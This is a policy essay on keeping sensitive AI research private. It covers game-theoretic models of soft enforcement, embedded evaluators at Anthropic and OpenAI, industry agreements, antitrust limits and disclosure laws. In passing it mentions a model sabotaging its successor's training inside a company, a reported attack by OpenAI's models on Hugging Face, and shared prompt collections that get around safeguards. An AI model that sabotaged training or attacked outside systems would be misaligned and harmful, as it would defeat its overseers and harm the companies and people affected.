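Game theorists call this kind of situation a repeated game. The same people deal with one another many times, so each has to consider how the others will respond later. A member who thinks only of personal advantage will keep the rule if:

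gain from breaking the rule < chance of detection × value of future access

Suppose access is worth 10 units a year to a member. The member has a yearly discount factor of 0.8, which means that a benefit next year counts for 80% as much as the same benefit now. People discount the future because they are impatient, and also because they may change jobs or the group may fall apart. Starting from next year, future access is worth:

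10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.8³ + … = 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40

If the others have a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the member expects to lose 20 by breaking the rule. Breaking it is therefore worthwhile if the member gains more than 20, which is the value of two years of access. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Value of future access | Gain above which the member breaks the rule |
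|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 | 20 |
| The others always detect a breach | 40 | 40 |
| The others detect only 5% of breaches | 40 | 2 |
| The discount factor is 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| The member plans to leave the group in two years | 14.4 | 7.2 |

Researchers who want credit for a result have to put their names on the paper, which makes a breach easy to detect. A private conversation with a friend at another company is much harder to trace. Soft enforcement should therefore prevent open publication better than it prevents private leaks, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to keep an idea from competing labs.

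The discount factor matters because many alignment researchers expect AI to transform the world soon. Someone who doubts that the group will still matter in five years has little reason to protect a place in it. Such people may still keep quiet because they fear that disclosure would cause harm, but then the threat of exclusion adds little.

The gain from publishing also tends to grow with the importance of the result. A modest finding might earn its author a conference paper, while a trick that cuts training costs by a third might earn a job offer worth more than anything a circle of colleagues could provide. Soft enforcement is therefore likely to protect minor secrets better than major ones. The gain may also be moral, since a member who believes that publication would save lives is unlikely to be deterred by losing access to some early drafts.

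If the text-ordering trick appears in another lab's model, the group cannot easily prove a breach, because the lab may have found the trick independently. Punishing members on suspicion weakens the incentive to be loyal, because loyal members may lose access too. If a loyal member has a 10% chance of being excluded for someone else's discovery, breaking the rule raises that risk by only 40 percentage points, to 50%. The gain needed to justify a breach then falls from 20 to 16.

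The other members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Excluding a brilliant researcher deprives them of that person's ideas, so they may be tempted to forgive. After excluding someone, the group can no longer threaten them with exclusion, so the former member has less reason to keep the group's other secrets. A temporary suspension avoids this problem but deters less. In the example, a member who is suspended for one year loses 8, which is enough to prevent a breach only if the gain is below 4.

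### Why the group has to stay small

A larger group has more results to share, which makes membership more valuable, but also more people who might leak them. If each of *n* people independently keeps every secret with probability *k*, the chance that they all do is *k*ⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for a group of 30. The same formula gives the largest group with a better than even chance of avoiding a leak.

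| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do | Largest group with a better than even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 68 people |
| 95% | 21% | 13 people |
| 90% | 4% | 6 people |

Conjecture concluded that its secrets would get out if it told all of them to everyone in the company. Even if each person were 95% reliable, at least one in a group of 30 would probably leak. Conjecture chose its percentages as illustrations and did not measure how often people leak.

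A network can grow larger if it shares each result with only some members. Conjecture points out that it is easier to keep one secret than a hundred, and to stay silent for a month than for ten years. If only six members of a large network know a particular result, and each is 99% likely to keep it secret, the result has a 94% chance of staying private. But access to results is also the reward meant to keep members loyal, so members who see only a few have less to lose by leaving.

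Leaks are also harder to trace in a large group, because there are more suspects. Conjecture's list of who knows each secret helps with this, although the company admits that the list is itself a minor security risk.

### People who never wanted access

The threat of exclusion deters only people who want access to the group's unpublished work. For anyone else, even a small gain justifies publishing. A graduate student may never have heard of the group. An engineer at a leading lab may already see better unpublished research at work, and a company like DeepSeek may see publication as a way to win users. The group can withhold its secrets from these people, but it can't discourage them from publishing their own findings.

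Access may not persuade researchers who want something else more. The 1939 plan for secrecy about nuclear fission would have let Joliot see other laboratories' manuscripts early, but that did not make up for the credit and funding he risked losing.

Access can still attract some people who would otherwise publish. An independent researcher without experienced colleagues might accept a rule of silence in return for good feedback. Recruiting one such person can reduce the risk more than recruiting a dozen careful people who would have kept quiet anyway. Unfortunately, the group's members would often be most nervous about trusting a secret to the people whose silence matters most.

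### Attempts to build a private network

Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought interpretability research might eventually have to become private, proposed a network of researchers from different organisations. Members would commit not to use their understanding of AI systems to advance capabilities, and would share their findings freely with one another.

The promise covers how members use an idea as well as whom they tell. Covering use fits the worry about faster progress, because a lab can use the text-ordering trick without publishing anything. But use is harder to observe than publication, since outsiders normally cannot tell whether an idea from the network made a company's next model train faster. Researchers at leading labs would find the promise especially awkward, because their employers pay them to improve models and may expect to benefit from whatever they learn. Soares did not say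 who would admit members or what would happen to one who broke the promise.

Soon after Conjecture published its policy, an independent alignment researcher made a more detailed proposal for a central hub where people could submit work that was not obviously safe to publish. The researcher described three people who might need the hub. One has found a trick that makes models learn much faster, but has no trusted contacts to tell. Another wants to know whether anyone has already tried a project, but fears that asking publicly would draw attention to an obscure capabilities method. The third works at a large company that has found something useful for alignment but won't release it, because the finding does nothing for capabilities and might reveal future products.

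Anyone could submit work to the hub, and each submission would have its own list of permitted readers, so that companies could keep material from their competitors. People with broad access would read the submissions and tell researchers when their projects overlapped or when someone else could help. The designer reasoned that the hub would need only ordinary security, because anyone who wanted the secrets would find it easier to hire a senior researcher for a lot of money than to organise a kidnapping.

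The designer consulted about a dozen people in the field. Most thought the hub might be useful if enough people joined, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and none was eager to do the coordinating. The designer also came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they were already willing to publish openly, which would defeat the hub's purpose. Managing the hub would probably have required paying well-informed, trusted people who could otherwise have been doing research.

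A dozen conversations are a small sample, but they reveal a problem with starting any such network. At first it has no results to offer, so nobody wants to join or minds being excluded. Soft enforcement works only once members have shared enough to make access valuable, so they must share the first material without its protection. Informal circles avoid this problem by growing slowly out of friendships, with people passing documents to those they already trust, but that also makes them hard to expand.

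One supporter still saw a real need and suggested a simpler version, in which everyone who joined would see everything in one shared workspace. That version would need much less coordination, but a single leak could expose far more. Another proposal would have given independent researchers access to a lab's private work in return for promises not to disclose it or compete with the lab. Its proposer conceded that few might apply, because academics and doctoral students want to publish.

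Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that people have tried to share safety evidence privately between labs and found it "very difficult in practice" for social and legal reasons. Staff at competing companies therefore learn about one another's safety methods mainly from published papers and reports, which often lack the details needed to copy those methods.

### Structured access for outside researchers

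A company with a powerful model already has something outsiders want, which helps it build a network. It can offer structured access, which gives researchers the controlled use of a model they need for a project without giving them the model itself. OpenAI's partnerships during the release of GPT-2 were an early example.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to learn what kinds of access safety researchers needed. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private companies, 26 used only models their own organisations had built. Academics mostly used open models or the interfaces that companies offered to customers. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on such an interface alone, probably because alignment research often involves retraining a model, and the interfaces of the time allowed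 little of that.

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. Some had dropped projects on abilities that appeared only in the largest models. Others could run their experiments but did not know enough about the model to interpret the results. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had probably had no such training.

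These researchers evidently valued access highly, so the threat of losing it could have been effective. Bucknall and Trager recommend tiers of access, with a basic level for many researchers and more sensitive material for those who have earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements. Even trusted researchers would get only what their project required. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets access, but acknowledge that fair criteria would be hard to write.

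A board of this kind could also stop a company from using the penalty for leaks against researchers who merely embarrass it. Tiers also make some findings hard to publish. If an experiment relies on confidential details about a model, the researcher may have to leave out the evidence that others need to check the result.

Outside access to finished models was also too limited to answer some safety questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Tests of the final version cannot reveal these problems, so Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators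 to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

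These arrangements combine soft enforcement with formal agreements. The evaluators get information the public cannot see and in return accept limits on what they publish. The terms differ between projects. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

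| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected tests |
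| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in categories agreed in advance, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluators can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it | How redactions and other limits affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

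Under another rule, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to its explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

The right to report a refusal gives evaluators some power. If a company hides too much, its evaluators can say publicly that they could not reach a conclusion. Such a statement does the company little harm if readers ignore it, but could do considerable harm if customers, employees or legislators take it seriously.

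A company's formal right to redact is a poor guide to how much it will redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later, it heavily redacted METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. This was probably because the earlier review relied only on a written risk report, while the later assessment drew on internal research data. Deeper access gives evaluators more to report, but it may also require them to omit more.

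OpenAI's terms disappointed critics because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

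OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The rule about employees protects OpenAI's secrets, but it also discourages the most useful people from talking to evaluators. An engineer who has noticed a problem may not want the company to know about the conversation. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and an evaluator cannot request a document without knowing it exists.

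The prospect of future access also gives the companies influence over the evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. An evaluator who leaked a secret would probably lose that opportunity, as the repeated game predicts. One who wrote a harsh report without breaking any rule might fear losing it too. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, apart from free computing power and a place to work. But an organisation whose research requires access to unreleased models still depends on the companies that have them.

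OpenAI announced METR as an assessor eleven days after METR published its alarming report on Anthropic, which is encouraging because a company that wanted only friendly evaluators would probably have chosen someone else. METR also works with more than one company, so it would not lose all its access if one of them ended the relationship. This makes it harder to intimidate than an evaluator with a single host.

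### When researchers share secrets with the companies

Scientists also have to trust AI companies, because they now share unpublished work with these companies by using their products. A mathematician who pastes half a proof into a coding tool has to trust that the company won't use it. If the company did, the mathematician would have trouble showing that it had.

Suppose the company publishes a complete proof by the same method a month later. The mathematician suspects that the company took the idea from the unfinished draft. The company replies that its researchers never saw the draft and that it did not train its model on users' work.

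The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can hear that a colleague's approach is working without reading any of the proof, and that may be enough to make a team try it. If this happened, the information spread by rumour, not through the coding tool. The company may also have chosen the method independently, since specialists often agree on which approaches look promising.

Outsiders could not settle such a dispute, because the company would hold most of the evidence, including records of who opened the mathematician's files, what data went into the model, and what instructions the model received. A cryptographic fingerprint of the draft would prove when the mathematician had the result, but not how the company got its own. An independent evaluator could inspect the company's records, but the assessments that OpenAI announced in November cover how its models behave and are monitored,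 not how the company treats users' work.

Scientists are in a weak position in this repeated game. They are unlikely to detect misuse, and a company with many millions of users loses almost nothing when one leaves. A scientist who leaves may lose much more, because the tools have become so useful. A proven case of copying could damage a company's reputation and drive away laboratories and businesses that pay for confidentiality, but a suspicion that nobody can prove has less effect.

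Such suspicions could weaken a policy of restraint whether or not they are justified. Researchers who worry that a company might reach their result first have a reason to publish quickly, even when the result deserves a long safety review. They could also stop using AI tools for sensitive work, but they would fall behind colleagues who kept using them.

### The costs of selective access

Soft enforcement relies on the fear of exclusion, so it works only if people want access. This makes it hard to stop access from becoming a mark of status. Conjecture told its staff that knowing a secret gave them no status. An organisation can try to maintain that attitude among its employees, but a network that needs membership to be desirable cannot. Members may then defend the rules to protect their position, and newcomers may hesitate to criticise the people who decide whom to admit. Millidge's complaint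 that secrecy shields weak ideas from criticism would apply to such a network too.

Outsiders also lose the chance to contribute. Established researchers win trust more easily because they have worked with the members before, so selective access tends to favour people with connections. Someone in another country, or with unusual ideas about alignment, may never get to show that they are trustworthy.

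Cotra thinks this exclusion could distort safety standards as well as slow research. A catastrophe would harm outside scientists along with everyone else, but they have less to gain than company employees from rapid AI progress. If only insiders and the evaluators they choose see the evidence, the people who set the standards may accept too much risk in return for speed.

When evidence is private, readers also have to trust whoever has seen it. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator is careless or too friendly to a company. Cotra does not expect complete openness. METR, where Cotra works, described its methods in a report on an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, but left out the prompts and code it had used.

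Readers of Transluce's pilot report may have to take a lot on trust. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. If the internal model turned out to be much less safe than the released ones, the committee would know and could act, but competing labs, outside researchers and the public could not learn this from the report.

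## What could make a publication rule cover the whole industry?

Trust and access can restrain only people who want them. A rule for the whole industry would also have to cover rival companies, independent researchers and anyone abroad who finds the same result. Governments can pass laws, companies can sign agreements with one another, and employers and funders can attach conditions to their money. As of December 2026, none of these reliably stops a private author from posting a machine learning paper.

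### When competitors cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the pressure on AI companies to neglect safety as a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to cooperate (high trust), gains a lot if everyone does (shared upside), loses little by cooperating alone (low exposure), gains little by defecting alone (low advantage), and does badly if everyone defects (shared downside).

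Suppose two labs have both found the text-ordering trick. Each lab values the outcome at 8 if both stay silent, 3 if both publish, 6 if it publishes alone and 0 if it stays silent alone. If a lab thinks its rival will stay silent with probability *t*, silence is worth 8*t* and publishing is worth 6*t* + 3(1 − *t*). Silence is better only if *t* is above 60%. Different values would change how confident the lab must be that its rival will stay silent.

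| Change | Trust needed for silence |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Shared upside: joint silence is worth 10 | 43% |
| Low exposure: silence alone is worth 2 | 33% |
| Low advantage: publishing alone is worth 4 | 43% |
| Shared downside: joint publication is worth 1 | 33% |
| Publishing alone is worth 9 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, a purely self-interested lab will publish even if it fully trusts its rival, so an agreement would need a penalty as well as good faith.

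Public appeals rarely change these values. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the 2023 open letter that asked labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

### What companies have signed

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared such information, including collections of prompts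 that get around a model's safeguards.

A member that discovers a hazard can therefore warn five competitors without publishing it. But members agree to share only certain categories of information, and the text-ordering trick doesn't fit any of them. Sharing is also voluntary. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The agreement doesn't cover SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers or the universities.

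Governments as well as companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on November 9, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The call remains open to new signers, which may explain the extra countries. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks.

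Most of the Paris Call's promises favour disclosure. Developers commit to reveal their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting models down. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and to share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no penalties. It mentions the danger of people removing safeguards from models, but it has no clause on withholding research, so OpenAI could publish the text-ordering trick without breaking it.

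### Why a joint promise may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

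Companies might not be able to defend such an agreement on safety grounds even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but the companies could first face years of litigation and the threat of triple damages.

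A promise not to publish papers is less clearly a limit on output, because labs give papers away and could still compete to sell models. Model weights can be a product, so a joint promise not to release them looks more like a limit on output. If the largest labs shared their methods with one another and hid them from everyone else, smaller rivals could complain that they were being shut out. A promise not to use the text-ordering trick at all would slow capabilities the most, but it is also the closest to a pause, so it probably carries the most legal risk.

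The legal risk also depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar ones. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Labs could adapt the shared-auditor version to publication by each hiring the same outside reviewer. But a plaintiff could use the commitments, checks and penalties that make a promise credible to help prove that competitors made one.

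On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over a promise to slow down AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead with an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say the agreement would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. These are allegations, but they may make company lawyers nervous about any public promise of joint restraint.

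Legal uncertainty also affects more modest cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect rivals copying their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. According to a Mercatus Center submission, US agencies had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and in February asked for comments on new guidance to build on them.

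Some AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration saw a broader request as an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competition. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competitors. An agreement to withhold research deserves the same suspicion, because it would also protect its members' commercial lead.

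Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* examines the tension between competition law and cooperation on AI. European law has its own test in Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The article exempts agreements that bring enough technical or economic benefit, provided that consumers get a fair share, the restrictions are necessary and substantial competition remains. A worldwide promise would have to satisfy both systems.

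### Contracts and grants

An employer can use a confidentiality contract to keep its employees from disclosing results, without needing its competitors to agree. The contract binds employees even after they leave, and the employer can sue if they break it. This method is well tested because companies use such contracts routinely, but it binds only the people who sign. American trade-secret law also allows people to discover a secret independently or work it out from a product they have bought. A lab could sue an engineer who leaked the text-ordering trick, but not a student who rediscovered it.

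A grant condition binds any researcher who accepts the money, including academics who don't work for a company. A foundation could require pre-publication review of risky alignment papers. Many public funders instead require openness. Since July 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health has required papers from its grants to be free to read as soon as they are published. An American university can also lose its exemption from export controls if a sponsor can veto publication. Grant conditions don't bind the companies that train the largest models, because those companies pay for their own research.

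### Review boards

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that each lab set up a catastrophic risk review board with at least one person from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would consult the board early, ideally before writing a paper or starting a large training run. They would also fill in a questionnaire about misuse, competition between labs and alternatives to full disclosure.

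The board would read the abstract of each finished paper and clear most papers immediately. It would study the others within perhaps two weeks and advise the lab's leaders to publish them, withhold them or remove some details. Judging by how much labs published in 2022, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review. Each lab would choose whether the board's decisions were binding.

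The board's members might have to contradict leaders who control their jobs, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation. Google DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, but the board's focus on long-term catastrophic risks would be new.

A review board inside one lab has no power over other labs. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could eventually run the reviews. One board for several labs would apply a more consistent standard, but it would also see confidential research from all of them. If it could block papers, the labs' agreement to obey it might raise the same competition-law questions as an agreement made directly between them.

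### Getting credit for a sealed paper

Wasil and colleagues also want researchers to receive credit for results they withhold. Under their proposal, a team would write its paper as usual, time-stamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short explanation of why it is not public. If another team published the same finding, the first team would release its paper with the original date. If nobody else published the finding within a set period, the first team could choose to publish anyway.

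A hash function can make the cryptographic fingerprint that serves as the time stamp. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the paper from the string. The authors publish the string immediately. When they later release the paper, anyone can run the function on it and check that the result matches the published string.

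Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*. He later revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force").

If the sealed file contains only a sentence or two, a rival could guess its contents and test each guess against the string, so the authors should add random characters to the file. The time stamp doesn't show that the result is correct. Someone could seal forty guesses about the best order for training texts and later open only the right one. A registry could discourage this by recording how many files each person has sealed.

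Other people also have to honour the original date of a withheld paper. The physicists' committee of 1940 could plausibly offer such dates because the journals had joined the scheme. For machine learning, NeurIPS would have to change its priority rule to recognise a sealed paper, and somebody neutral would have to decide whether two papers report the same finding. Employers and hiring committees could rely on a trusted referee who had read the paper in confidence.

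The social sciences have a partial precedent. Researchers there time-stamp their plans for an experiment in a registry and can keep them private until the experiment is finished. They usually expect to publish soon, so the registry doesn't have to make up for years without publication.

Wasil and colleagues admit that researchers who seal a paper would probably share citations with whoever published first. Sealing would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, what a lab loses by staying silent alone. If it raised the value of staying silent alone from 0 to 2 in the earlier example, the lab would need 33% trust instead of 60%. Sealing would not restrain an author who wants attention immediately. The sealed paper may also contain useful details that the rival's paper lacks, so someone should review it again before release.

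### Laws that require disclosure

Governments can impose a rule on people who never agreed to it. The main laws written for the most powerful AI models require companies to disclose information. The table compares these laws with older rules that restrict disclosure.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Models made solely for scientific research | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
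| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of very large models, with most duties limited to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Universities and most small companies | In force since January 2026 |
| US export controls | People who send controlled technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals | Most information that is already public | In force, but without the rescinded general rule on model weights |
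| US classification | Government staff and contractors | Most private research | In force |
| US funding rules for dangerous biology | Institutions that take federal money | Most privately funded work | An order of May 2025 paused some funding and called for a stricter policy |

The EU AI Act requires developers to document how they designed and trained a model, and to show that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must protect trade secrets. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

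In California, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets or information that would endanger the public, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a Californian lab uses the text-ordering trick to train a model it sells in Europe. California requires the lab to publish how it assesses whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but lets it keep the trick secret. European officials can ask how the lab trained the model, and may learn about the trick, but they cannot pass it on to competitors. Neither law stops the lab from publishing the trick.

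Congress has considered changing some of these duties. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that another draft would override state AI laws, possibly including California's.

### Laws that restrict disclosure

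Export controls are a poor way to stop publication because US regulations generally exclude technology that is already public. A lab may need a licence to share a controlled method privately with a foreign colleague but not to post it publicly. Anthropic's licence requirement of June 2026 covered access to its models, not papers about them.

Classification can impose much stricter secrecy, with criminal penalties, but it normally covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons information is an exception. The government can also order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security, but a researcher who posts the text-ordering trick without applying for a patent never goes through that review.

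Funding rules for dangerous biology are closer to a publication rule. Under a 2012 US policy, if officials could not reduce a project's risks enough, they could ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily, or they could classify the research or withdraw its funding. The May 2025 order proposed barring violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The risk of losing funding gives universities a strong reason to cooperate, and the 2012 policy listed the pathogens and types of experiment it covered. The largest AI labs don't need grants, and they have no comparable list.

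Felstead argues that the cleanest solution to the competition problem would be a law requiring developers to stop work when their models cross certain danger thresholds. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with one another. A law requiring them to withhold papers could solve the problem in the same way, but US courts presume that government bans on publication are unconstitutional. The voluntary review of cryptography papers arose partly because the government's legal powers were doubtful.

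A law on how companies use a method, or when they can sell a model, would probably be easier to defend than a ban on describing the method. It could also apply to a lab that keeps the text-ordering trick secret and trains with it. But an American law could not stop a developer in China from discovering the trick and publishing it there.
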